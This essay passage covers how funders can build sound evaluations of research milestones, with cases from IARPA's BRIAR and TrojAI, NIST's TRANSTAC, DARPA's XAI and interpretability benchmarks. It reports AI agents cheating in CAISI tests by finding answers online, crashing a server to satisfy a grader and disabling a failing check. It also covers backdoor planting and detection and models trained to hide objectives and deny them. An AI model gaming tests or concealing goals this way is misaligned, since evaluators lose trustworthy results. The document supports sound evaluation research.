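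Suppose the evaluation team builds 20 flawed models and a tool finds 16, matching the claimed rate of 80 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit the result, still runs from about 58 to 92 percent. If the tool finds 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

Testing several teams makes the problem worse. If all five tools have a true rate of 70 percent, each has about a 24 percent chance of finding 16 or more out of 20, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 74 percent (1 − 0.7625⁵). The programme manager would probably announce that a team had reached the milestone when none had. A small test can also fail a good tool, since one with a true rate of 80 percent would score below 16 more than a third of the time.

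| Flawed models in the test | Pass mark | Chance that a 70% tool passes | Chance that at least one of five 70% tools passes | Chance that an 80% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 74% | 63% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 8% | 56% |
| 100 | 75 | 16% | 59% | 91% |

With 100 models and a pass mark of 80, weak tools rarely pass by luck, but a tool that exactly meets its claim of 80 percent is only slightly more likely to pass than to fail. Lowering the mark to 75 makes that tool likely to pass, but also lets more weak tools through. One solution is to use the lower mark and retest each passing tool on 100 new models. A tool with a true success rate of 80 percent passes both tests about 83 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five tools with a 70 percent rate passes both is about 13 percent.

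These calculations assume that the results on different models are independent. If the evaluators plant each of ten flaws in ten models, a tool that misses a flaw in one model will probably miss it in the other nine, so the test provides little more evidence than a test with ten models.

### Count the false alarms

A tool that calls every model flawed will detect 100 percent of the flawed models. The detection rate therefore means little unless the test also includes clean models and the evaluators count how many of them the tool flags.

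In IARPA's BRIAR program, a system that compares two recordings to decide whether they show the same person must recognise at least 85 percent of true matches in every phase. The rate at which it may wrongly match two different people falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent. A system that only just meets each target would therefore have the same true-match rate for four years while cutting its false-match rate a hundredfold.

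Suppose the evaluators in the invented programme test two of the tools on 100 flawed and 100 clean models, and a developer later uses both tools on 1,000 new models, 100 of which are flawed.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models found, out of 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged, out of 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Expected alarms among the 1,000 new models | 350 | 94 |
| Share of those alarms that are correct | 23% | 81% |

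If the pass mark is 80 and nobody counts false alarms, A passes and B fails. The result reverses if the pass mark is 75 with no more than 5 false alarms per 100 clean models. The developer would almost certainly prefer B, because with A its staff would be looking for flaws that don't exist in response to more than three quarters of the alarms. B's advantage is a little uncertain, since 2 false alarms out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent, and at that rate only 55 percent of B's alarms would be correct.

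Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many test cases. A tool that flags none of 20 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of 16 percent. BRIAR's evaluators can check a rate of 0.01 percent because they can compare each person in the test videos with everyone in a database. The last test set has 800 people to look up and 2,000 in the database, which allows up to 1.6 million comparisons. Each clean model gives a detection tool only one chance to raise a false alarm, so confirming a rate of one per 10,000 would take many thousands of clean models.

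### Set the baseline and stop moving the target

The evaluation team should run the baseline itself, so that the comparison is fair. In the example, the baseline might be a person who asks the model questions for a day. OpenAI points out that a model's performance also depends on the harness, the setup that governs how it uses tools and keeps track of information. If AI agents ask the questions, their harness needs to be as good as the one the performers' tools use.

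In slides on lessons from a trial evaluation, NIST recommends scoring known systems to help interpret the results. The evaluators might include an old method with well-known weaknesses and a tool that guesses at random, which should score poorly if the test is sound.

It is hard to fix everything in advance. IARPA called BRIAR's targets preliminary and reserved the right to revise the evaluation method at any time. NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* advises evaluators to adjust as they learn more about the system and its users. But a funder that can change the target can also use that power to help a favourite team that is failing. A reasonable compromise is to make changes only between rounds, record the date and the reason, and apply them to all performers.

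Performers should know the metric, the threshold, the baseline and the scoring program. BRIAR gives its performers scripts for running the official test procedure on their own machines. The scripts let them find misunderstandings early and don't reveal any answers.

### Build the test set and lock it away

Evaluators need to know the right answers, and sometimes they have to create them. For ASSIST, NIST had to judge whether a sensor could tell where a soldier was. Schlenoff explains in *Applying the System Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluation (SCORE) Framework* that the team marked 101 points indoors and outdoors, each surveyed to within two centimetres. To test whether sensors could locate a gunman, it marked firing lines at distances of up to 300 metres and built wooden structures as obstacles. Evaluators also create a known answer when they plant a flaw in a model, as in auditing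 games, where one team plants the flaw and others try to find it.

Evaluators give up some realism this way. NIST describes a "balancing act" between conditions that show a system at its best and conditions that resemble real use. To balance the two, it tested the TRANSTAC systems at several levels. It fed recordings to the separate components, had people use whole systems in a quiet room, and then sent Marines outdoors with them. A team testing flaw detectors could similarly start with crude flaws in small models and move on to subtle ones in large models.

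The evaluators should give each clean model some harmless training, about as much as the extra training the flawed models get. If only the flawed models get extra training, a tool may learn to detect that training instead of the flaws. The evaluators also have to confirm that every planted flaw shows up in the model's behaviour, because it would be unfair to penalize a tool for missing a flaw that the training failed to produce.

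For TRANSTAC, NIST collected recorded conversations months before the test, gave developers most of them to train on and kept the rest. It used about 3,200 of the held-back utterances in one set of tests. *Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems* (Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2008) reports that in the July 2007 round the team also wrote a scenario about an everyday civilian situation for which the developers had no training data. This checked whether the systems worked outside the subjects they were trained on.

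A sequestered test set is one that only the evaluation team can see. In the invented programme, the performers would get some practice models with the answers, and perhaps a list of the broad types of flaw. The test models would have random file names, and the answer key would be on a separate machine that only two or three people can access, with a log of each time they do.

In BRIAR, by contrast, IARPA gives performers most of the test data so that they can analyse their mistakes and discuss them with the evaluators. Performers may also use the data to measure their systems, but not to train them, and the people in the test videos don't appear in the training data that the evaluation team supplies. The programme manager decides whether to use additional sequestered data.

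Teams that are banned from training on the test data can still try twenty versions of their system on it and submit the best one. The test sets also overlap. The set for the end of the first phase has 300 people to identify, 200 of whom were in the previous set, and the performers receive all of it three months before they deliver their software. Sharing the test data is probably worse for planted flaws, because researchers could study 100 flawed models one at a time until they knew every answer.

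### Rehearse, then run the blind round

The evaluation team should rehearse the whole process with material it doesn't need to keep secret. NIST uses dry runs to sort out how teams submit their work and how evaluators score it. In BRIAR, performers deliver software in a standard container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and they are available in weekly or fortnightly meetings to help fix problems. The rehearsal doesn't count toward the final results, so performers can see all of it, including their scores.

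The evaluators should also test the scoring program by giving it answers whose scores they already know, such as a perfect set and one in which every model is labeled flawed. Testing with very poor results might have caught the fault in the National Bureau of Standards' speech-scoring program.

TRANSTAC shows why it helps to rehearse the people as well. Each ten-minute scenario paired a Marine with an Iraqi Arabic speaker, who had to exchange certain facts through the translation system. The same pair repeated the scenario with every system. In earlier rounds, the first system tested was at a disadvantage because the speakers didn't know the scenarios yet. NIST added a day of practice before the July 2007 round, but the first system still scored higher when NIST retested it at the end. The team planned to test all the systems in parallel the next time.

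In the blind round, the performers hand over a finished tool and the evaluators run it. The evaluators should run every tool on the same models with the same time limit, on computers without an internet connection. Performers see nothing until the round is over, except a message if their software crashes. As a precaution, BRIAR also has each team submit its own test results with its final software, before the government's test. A team that reports 90 percent and then scores 70 should explain the difference.

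People are harder to keep blind than software. After several repetitions, a Marine might know the right answer even when the translator had garbled it. NIST therefore had an evaluation team member record each answer the Marine reported, and checked for the rare cases that didn't match the translator's output. Most of the Iraqi speakers understood English and could have replied without the translator, so in the indoor tests they wore headphones that played white noise whenever someone spoke English.

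An analyst who uses the five flaw detectors in turn on the same model will remember what the earlier ones found. To avoid this, the evaluators could randomly assign each analyst a different detector for each model. They would need more analysts, since people vary in skill and a handful wouldn't even out the differences. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

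### Settle disputes and write the report

Performers will object to some of the results, and they will sometimes be right. Suppose Tool B's inventors say that one of its two false alarms was correct, because the supposedly clean model had picked up a real flaw during its original training. The evaluators can't dismiss this, since they know only that they didn't plant a flaw themselves.

The rules for objections should exist before the round starts. Teams might have two weeks to object in writing, and someone who doesn't know which team objected could then rule on each objection. If the evaluators remove a model, they should remove it for all five teams and report the scores both with and without it. This would make it harder for a team to drop inconvenient cases after seeing its score, as the monitoring team did when its score rose from 84 to 91 percent. A team may have to see the disputed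 model to argue its case, and the evaluators then can't use that model again.

The report should give the claim, the conditions, the scores with their intervals, the false alarms, the baseline, and any changes from the plan. It should also say where each tool failed. For TRANSTAC, NIST scored speech recognition, translation and the artificial voice separately, so a developer could see which component was limiting the system's performance.

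BRIAR shares each performer's results with the other performers and with interested government agencies. The public may see much less. Weiss and colleagues could publish the method NIST used to test the TRANSTAC translators, but restrictions on the data kept them from publishing the detailed results, so readers can learn very little about how well the translators worked. A funder who wants the results made public should write that into the contract before anyone knows what they are.

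### Decide on the money, then find out why

The evaluation team reports whether a tool reached its milestone, and the programme manager makes the go/no-go decision. Keeping these jobs apart lets the manager keep a team that narrowly missed, perhaps because no other team is trying its approach, without anyone adjusting the score. Written reasons for such exceptions would help the manager's superiors notice if the same team kept getting them.

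BRIAR's contracts cover the first 18 months, followed by optional periods of 18 and 12 months. IARPA decides whether to take up the options based on performance, programme goals, funding and its own priorities. It assumed when planning the data collection that there would be four performers in the first phase, three in the second and two in the third, though it allowed for other numbers. Teams could therefore guess from the start that passing a threshold might not be enough to stay in the programme, because they were also competing for a shrinking number of places.

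Programmes often neglect to analyse their results once funding decisions have been made. As Maxwell found with Babel, a programme can end without anyone learning why its scores varied. BRIAR at least planned for this analysis. Its evaluators label the recordings they supply with distance, camera angle, air turbulence and other conditions, so an analyst can see which conditions lower the scores. For planted flaws, the labels would include the type of flaw, how the evaluators trained it in and the size of the model. An average score of 76 percent could come from 95 percent on one training method and 57 percent on another, and a developer would need to know which method more closely resembles the way real flaws arise.

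At this point, the performers can see nearly everything. If the evaluators don't plan to reuse the test models, they can release them with the answers, which helps the performers improve and lets outsiders check the scoring.

### Signs that an evaluation has gone wrong

Leaked test material can be hard to spot from scores alone. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its AI agent tests for signs of cheating. In a test made up of hacking puzzles whose answers are secret strings of text, GPT-5 had found answers online in three cases and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in one. Agents had also found an answer that CAISI accidentally left in a configuration file. In another test, on repairing software bugs, o3 looked up the corrected code for 2 of 498 tasks.

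These numbers are small, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. A leaked answer gets the same score as one the agent worked out itself, so CAISI had to look at what the agents did. A language model searched the records, and people confirmed the successful cases. On the puzzles, only the newer and more capable agents cheated in this way, so an environment that was secure against last year's models may not be secure against this year's. CAISI now recommends that evaluators review transcripts.

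To test flaw detectors, the evaluators could build a few new models just before each round. If a tool finds 90 percent of the flaws in six-month-old models but only 60 percent of similar flaws in new ones, the performers have probably learned something about the old ones. This could happen without theft, for example if a researcher mentioned a detail at a conference or the evaluators reused models from the rehearsal.

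**Tuning to repeated rounds** produces a similar gap without any leak. A team that gets only a total score each time can still keep the changes that raise it and drop the rest, and after enough rounds the tool fits those particular models. Typically, scores rise steadily over several rounds, then fall when the evaluators replace the test set. Evaluators can guard against this by limiting the number of scored attempts, giving less detailed feedback, and saving some models for the final round. BRIAR's programme manager could learn a lot by comparing each system's scores on the shared and sequestered data.

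When scoring is faulty, several performers often pass the same item in a strange way. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, agents had to break into a server through a particular weakness, but the scoring program checked only for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. The program marked one task as solved after GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. Several other models also found ways around the intended weakness, and some tasks had loopholes that more than one model used. In the software test, o4-mini passed 5 of the 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks but wouldn't have worked as real repairs. In one case, it switched off the failing check. Evaluators can find such errors by manually checking a random sample of passes, as well as the failures that performers complain about.

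**A late result** is the easiest failure to predict, because it follows from the schedule. In BRIAR's first phase, the software is due in month 16, the government tests it in month 17, and the phase ends after month 18. If the test slips by two months, the programme manager will have to decide on the next phase without the results, and will probably rely on the performers' own test reports. A funder can leave more time between test and decision, or extend contracts by a few months while the evaluators finish.

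**Coaching by the evaluation team** is harder to define, because evaluators are supposed to help developers. Schlenoff describes NIST's tests as formative, meaning that they help developers improve a system while it is still being built. BRIAR's evaluation team supplies training data, converts performers' own images to simulate longer distances, and gives regular feedback. To keep this fair, IARPA guarantees each performer only one conversion per phase and gives the converted images to every team.

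Evaluators sometimes help one team pass, for example by suggesting a fix in a private call or explaining why a test item went wrong. After a while they have a stake in that team's method, because a low score would reflect on their own advice. Possible signs are frequent private meetings with one team, an evaluator who defends that team's results to the manager, or a team that prepares for a type of flaw nobody has announced. Evaluators can avoid most of this by answering questions in writing and sending the answers to all the teams.

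Developers can also influence an evaluation. In TRANSTAC, they trained the Marines for 90 minutes each morning to use their systems. The developers knew the systems best, and an unskilled user would have made a good system look bad. But a developer could also have taught the Marines to avoid phrases that the system handled badly, so an evaluator should probably sit in on such sessions.

### What the evaluation costs

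IARPA's leaders report that a quarter to a third of the agency's spending goes to testing. Much of that money probably goes to work like the testing for BRIAR, which is supported by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an Army research centre and NIST. The evaluation team was to make field recordings about every six months, using drones, cameras on poles or buildings, and telephoto equipment. Each research dataset would include at least 200 volunteers, and IARPA expected each data release to take up about 50 terabytes.

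Tests with people need a lot of staff. TRANSTAC's July 2007 round had ten Marines and ten Iraqi Arabic speakers, along with transcribers in both languages, people to check that the dialogues went as planned, a data specialist, someone to manage the white noise and a videographer.

A flaw-detection programme would need many models. If each one cost $5,000 to train and check, which is again an invented figure, a round with 100 flawed and 100 clean models would cost $1 million, and a retest on new models would cost up to $1 million more. If evaluation takes a quarter of the budget, a programme needs about $8 million in total to pay for both rounds, with $6 million going to the five teams. A round with 20 of each would cost only $200,000, but if none of the five tools met the claim, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one passed, unless they exceeded the false-alarm limit.

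The official share probably understates the total spent on testing, because performers also spend research money on taking the tests. BRIAR's teams have to appoint someone to prepare the software, report repeatedly on their own tests and pay for the computers to store the data. NIST learned to keep this burden down in TIDES, a programme on extracting and summarising information from foreign-language text that Charles Wayne ran in the early 2000s. Its *Lessons Learned* recommends reasonable timetables, measures that are easy to understand, and submissions that the research systems already produce or can easily produce.

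## Judging interpretability claims

In the invented programme for detecting planted flaws, the evaluators had an answer key because they had planted the flaws themselves. For most interpretability claims, evaluators have no answer key to check against. Suppose a researcher reports that a pattern inside a language model represents the user being upset, and shows twenty conversations in which the pattern is strong and the user sounds upset. The pattern might instead respond to exclamation marks, short sentences or complaints about refunds, any of which could fit the same twenty conversations.

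Readers also tend to accept explanations that make sense to them. Evaluators who ask a panel of experts whether an explanation seems right will mostly learn how familiar it sounds. A model might do arithmetic in a way no person would, and the panel could easily reject the correct explanation.

### Three claims that need different tests

When researchers say that an interpretability method works, they may mean that a mechanism they describe is real, that their tool finds hidden flaws, or that the tool does better than a method that uses fewer resources. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

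Evaluators can check that a mechanism is real by intervening in the model and seeing whether the predicted effect follows. If an internal pattern represents an upset user, then strengthening it in a conversation with a cheerful user should make the model apologise or offer comfort, and suppressing it when the user is upset should make the model stop doing so. Neither change should affect the model's arithmetic. The researchers should write these predictions down first, and somebody else should choose the conversations. Evaluators also need to strengthen a random pattern by the same amount, because a large enough change to almost any part of a model can make it behave oddly. A failed prediction doesn't always disprove the claim, since the model may have a backup mechanism that takes over when the first stops working.

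A tool for finding hidden flaws needs a blind test on models with planted flaws, with clean models mixed in. It can pass even if its inventors are wrong about why it works. A correct account of one mechanism doesn't show that the method would find an unknown flaw, because the researcher usually knew what to look for.

If the claim is that the tool beats simpler methods, the evaluators have to run the simpler methods too, with the same time and effort. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for methods that steer a language model towards a chosen concept. Putting the instruction in the prompt steered the model better than every interpretability method tested. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people then try to label, weren't competitive at steering or at recognising when a concept was present.

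### TrojAI: hidden backdoors and a locked server

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, is the closest ARPA precedent for testing whether tools can find hidden flaws. It was a security programme, but its performers had to do what many interpretability researchers hope to do, which is to find something that a finished model's builder has hidden in it. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a model might read traffic signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a different sign when it has a small red shape stuck on it. An attacker can plant a trojan by adding mislabelled examples that contain the trigger to the training data.

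*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the tests in detail. The programme manager, evaluators and performers wrote it together, so its general conclusions deserve more caution than its scores.

The evaluation team included two university-run laboratories, Sandia National Laboratories and NIST, which ran the tests. Over the programme the team built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with trojans. They ranged from tiny networks that spot malicious PDF files to language models with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The team did not use another 28,235 models, which were either surplus or not accurate enough.

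The evaluators tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool, because a badly trained clean model that keeps confusing two signs behaves much like one with a trojan. In many of the trojaned models, they also put the trigger on images it wasn't meant to affect and left the labels unchanged, which taught the models the intended rule instead of a general reaction to red shapes.

NIST usually divided a round's models into three sets. It published the training set with the answers, scored the detectors on a hidden test set, and kept a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the test. Early training sets had about a thousand models. Later ones were much smaller, sometimes just one clean and one flawed model, because real users won't have a thousand examples to learn from.

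Performers submitted each detector in a software container through Google Drive, since NIST's policy didn't allow outside connections to the server. The server checked for new files about every ten minutes, ran each detector on an isolated machine without internet access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, and could check on a separate server whether their software ran. NIST considered letting performers run the test models on their own computers, but researchers could then have intervened by hand when a detector performed poorly. For official results, a detector also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of models, so that it would still be useful after the programme.

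### How NIST scored the detectors

Each detector reported a probability that a model contained a trojan. At first, NIST ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always reports 50 percent scores 0.69, and NIST set the target for early rounds at half that, 0.345.

This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that is right about 90 models in 100, but 99.9 percent sure every time, scores 0.69, the same as guessing. Performers therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. That improved their scores but not their ability to tell flawed models from clean ones.

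NIST later made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen flawed model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. The change solved the problem, but ROC-AUC doesn't show what an individual score means. A detector that gave every clean model 1 percent and every flawed model 2 percent would get a perfect ROC-AUC, yet someone with a single model to check wouldn't know how to interpret "2 percent". Evaluators who use ROC-AUC should also fix a threshold and report the false alarms at that threshold.

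### What happened in the rounds

The table gives average scores from the evaluators' later analysis of nine rounds. The averages include only the better detectors, normally those with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, so they overstate how well detectors performed overall. In the two rounds marked with an asterisk, the evaluators loosened these thresholds because too few detectors met them.

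| Round | What the models did | Models tested | Detectors that qualified | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classified images of signs | 288 | 14 | 0.90 |
| January 2022 | Summarised text | 420 | 25 | 0.88 |
| September 2022 | Classified images of signs | 216 | 96 | 0.92 |
| December 2022 | Spotted malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 | 0.95 |
| August 2023 | Moved through a simulated world | 296 | 19 | 0.99 |
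| November 2023 | Spotted malicious Android apps | 120 | 20 | 0.95 |
| March 2024* | Spotted malicious network traffic | 48 | 3 | 0.81 |
| August 2024* | Identified how malware was packed | 462 | 5 | 0.72 |
| September 2024 | Played a memory game | 48 | 17 | 0.95 |

Scores didn't rise steadily over time, which is unsurprising because each round posed a new problem. Results were worst in the August 2024 malware round, where the qualifying detectors had an average cross-entropy of 0.67, hardly better than always answering 50 percent.

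Detectors also did much worse on some triggers than their average scores suggest. In the January 2022 round, they correctly classified 86 percent of models without one type of trigger phrase but only 32 percent of models with it. In a May 2021 text round, the figures for one kind of single-word trigger were 90 and 47 percent. A funder who saw only the overall score wouldn't have known that an attacker could beat most of the detectors by choosing the right phrase.

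The evaluators couldn't test every combination of trigger, model and training method. They estimated that the settings they controlled in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, and they had analysed around 300. Even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end chip. According to IARPA, the evaluation team analysed the submissions after each round to find the conditions under which detectors worked. Babel lacked this kind of follow-up.

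NIST also looked for signs that teams had overfitted their detectors. In the February 2021 round, one team's early detectors did very well on the published models and badly on the sequestered ones. Its next detector did worse on the published models but better on the sequestered ones, and reached the target. In the cases that NIST examined, detectors did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, so the teams don't seem to have overfitted to the test models by submitting repeatedly.

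Detectors often failed on models from other rounds, though, even when all the rounds concerned images. One team's later detectors carried over better than its early ones, which the evaluators counted as a success. On the *Results* page explaining its leaderboard, NIST cautions that a score applies only to the dataset it came from and doesn't show how good a detector is in general.

### Probes and pictures

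The evaluation team also tested some interpretability methods directly, and one of these experiments shows how much a control can change the meaning of a result. The team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell when a trojan in a language model was active. The probes worked very well, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 at the best layer of each model. (A language model processes text through a series of layers.)

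But some probes also worked well on the raw input, before the model had done any processing. These probes had probably just learned to recognise the trigger words. The team then added the last word of the trigger to the clean examples as a decoy. After that, the probes did no better than guessing on the raw input but did well after about four layers, which is much better evidence that they had found something the model computes. The probes still needed labelled examples of the trojan at work, so they can't find a flaw that nobody knows about.

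The team also entered a public competition in 2024 for tools that produce a picture of a hidden trigger. The organisers had planted 16 trojans in one image classifier and told the competitors about 12 of them. They showed the pictures to 100 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. The team's tool had the second-highest average among the competitors. For a clownfish trigger, 92 percent of people chose correctly, and for a fork 85 percent. Only 3 percent did for an apple and 5 percent for elephant skin, both below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. This is a good way to test explanations because people's choices are checked against a right answer, and the result doesn't depend on whether they find the explanation convincing.

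### What TrojAI's final report concluded

TrojAI's performers settled on two main ways of finding trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It's fast and did best on small models, but got worse as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would make the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the gain didn't always carry over to the holdout models. That supports ARPA's practice of funding several approaches at once.

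In its second phase, the programme also asked performers to remove trojans. It scored each method by multiplying the share of the trojan's success that the method eliminated by the share of normal accuracy that the model kept, so a method that halved the trojan's success without reducing accuracy would score 0.5. In the performers' chapter on their own methods, one image-model technique scored 0.97, compared with 0.52 for a simple alternative that deletes some of the model's connections. The figures are comparable because both use NIST's scoring rule, but the performers chose the alternative, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. The final report treats complete removal as unsolved.

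Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Four teams had achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in a language-model round in April 2024, but that round had only 12 test models, whose trojans used fixed words as triggers and worked more than 95 percent of the time. The programme had barely started on triggers such as an abstract topic or the general course of a conversation.

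### DARPA's explainable-AI programme

TrojAI could score everyone on the same test because a model either had a planted trojan or didn't. DARPA's explainable-AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, was harder to score. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe its aim as creating AI systems whose models and decisions people can understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams worked on systems that explain themselves, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

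*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for prospective performers, listed challenge problems in data analysis and autonomous systems. Performers were to use their own test problems for the first 18 months and then move to common problems set by the government evaluator.

The managers dropped the common problems because they thought it would be more useful to let teams explore different methods in different fields. The teams designed and ran their own studies, in which people used a system with its explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each study, including its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. About 12,700 people took part, roughly 1,900 of them guided by a researcher and the rest on their own.

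In a retrospective at the end of the programme, its managers and lead evaluator wrote that user studies were still the best way to judge explanations, and that teams combining computer scientists with psychologists or design researchers were best at this. They had assumed that making a system explainable would reduce its performance, but found evidence that training a system to explain itself can sometimes improve performance. They didn't think any one kind of explanation would suit every user, and said the field still needed established measures of whether an explanation works.

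This arrangement separated performers from judges less than TrojAI's did. An evaluator who grades the study design can catch a badly chosen sample or a missing comparison, but the performer still chooses the task and what to compare the explanation with. In the drug trials, sponsors had an advantage even when the methods were sound.

XAI also tested something different from what safety researchers usually mean by an interpretability claim. A study can show that people make better decisions when they see an explanation, even if the explanation is wrong about what happens inside the model. Measuring whether people can predict the system's mistakes is a better guide to the truth than measuring how satisfied they feel.

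### Anthropic's auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) report the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are the automatic graders that developers use to train language models, and they have quirks that a model can exploit. The researchers gave the model invented documents describing such quirks, for example that the graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other quirks that it had only read about.

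Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

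The result is good evidence that access helps, although only one team failed, and it may have been unlucky or weaker than the others. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability tools help, because the successful teams also had the training data. That data contained the documents about the graders' quirks, and anyone who found those documents would have most of the answer.

The game was independent in one important respect, because the teams didn't know the answer and so couldn't tune their methods to find it. But the same company planted the objective, decided how hard to make it, set the rules on access and published the result. A company that wants to show that audits work could choose an objective its tools are likely to find, perhaps without noticing. It would also have had less reason to publish if all four teams had failed. The game used one model, which had a hidden objective,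 so it doesn't show how often a team would report an objective in a model that had none.

An outside group could make the audit more independent by choosing and planting the objective, including some models without one, and agreeing with the company beforehand that the result would be published whatever it was. The company could still supply the base model and the computers. Marks and colleagues deserve credit for making their own audit blind, which few developers do, but a funder should treat the result as a promising internal trial.

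### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark lets people who didn't invent a method compare it with other methods on the same problems. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests two kinds of claim about mechanisms, using four tasks and five models.

One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that do a particular job. Each method selects the parts it rates as important for a task, such as simple arithmetic. The test keeps the activity of those parts and replaces the rest with activity recorded on a different input. If the selection is good, the model should still give the right answer. One of the five models is artificial and has a known circuit, so evaluators can compare a method's selection for that model with the correct one.

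The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity that it needs for a task. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples labelled with the quantity, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw internal activity. Geiger, one of the benchmark's authors, had led the work that introduced distributed alignment search and so had a stake in its success. The result is still plausible, since a method that learns from labels should beat one that doesn't, but an outside evaluation team would remove the doubt.

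In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Better scores on the measures researchers usually optimise didn't reliably bring better performance in practical uses. One newer design did slightly worse on those measures but much better at keeping distinct concepts apart. A funder who had set a milestone on one of the usual measures could have ended support for the more useful design.

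The newest of these tests again uses planted flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools, so the researchers could compare the tools with fairly few resources.

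The most effective tools had other AI models write a wide variety of questions for the model under investigation. This supports the case for a strong baseline, because a good questioner doesn't need to look inside the model. Some of the lead researchers were in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, but the team released the models and the agent, so outsiders can repeat the work. The release also means the models are no longer secret, and a developer can practise on all 56. These models share only 14 behaviours, so the benchmark is smaller than it looks.

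### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The main objection to TrojAI, auditing games and AuditBench is that a tool could find every flaw the evaluators plant and still miss the ones that arise in ordinary training. If planting a flaw leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, the tool may be detecting those traces rather than the flaw.

There is good evidence that the way a flaw is planted affects how easily it is found. In TrojAI, a flawed model that began as a copy of a public model was significantly easier to catch, because a detector could look for odd changes from the original. The evaluators therefore preferred to train models from scratch, but they couldn't afford to do that with large language models, so their language-model scores are probably too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from invented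 documents rather than from demonstrations, and that stronger training against confessing made audits harder.

Planted flaws also show up more reliably than natural ones. TrojAI's evaluators used only trojans that worked most of the time so that they would have a clear answer key, but a natural flaw might show up in one conversation out of fifty. The evaluation team tested weaker trojans using models it had left out of two rounds.

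In a question-answering round, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. In the April 2024 language-model round, the four detectors that had perfect scores got worse by very different amounts, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The second comparison involved only a dozen of the weaker models, so its exact figures don't mean much. But the loss varied so much between detectors and rounds that a funder can't subtract a standard amount from a score on planted flaws to account for realism.

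Natural flaws also make it harder to decide which detections are correct. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary data, such as expecting grass wherever there is a cow. An attacker could exploit one much as they would a planted trojan. TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged clean models for this reason, and NIST counted those flags as mistakes. That suits a user who wants to catch sabotage, but a user who wants to know whether the model is safe would want the warning. The final report says in one passage that the programme overcame the problem, but in another it lists the problem as a topic for future research, which seems closer to the truth.

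Supporters of planted flaws reply that evaluators can make them harder to find. Mazeika (2023) describes a public competition, separate from IARPA's programme, in which one track asked entrants to plant trojans that detectors would miss. The organisers then used the winning method in the final round. The competition also limited repeated guessing by giving entrants in the detection track five attempts in total on the test set of 1,000 networks, according to the rules in *Tracks*. A funder could sensibly pay a separate team to hide flaws as well as it can, since this gives somebody a reason to find the tools' weak spots. The tests would still cover only flaws that people can think of and know how to plant.

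Another reply is that a test can be useful even if it's too easy. A tool that misses crude planted flaws probably isn't ready for subtle natural ones, so the test can save a funder from backing it. This is a good argument for using planted flaws to reject tools, but it does little to justify trusting a tool that passes. A developer deciding whether to release a model will care mostly about whether that trust is justified.

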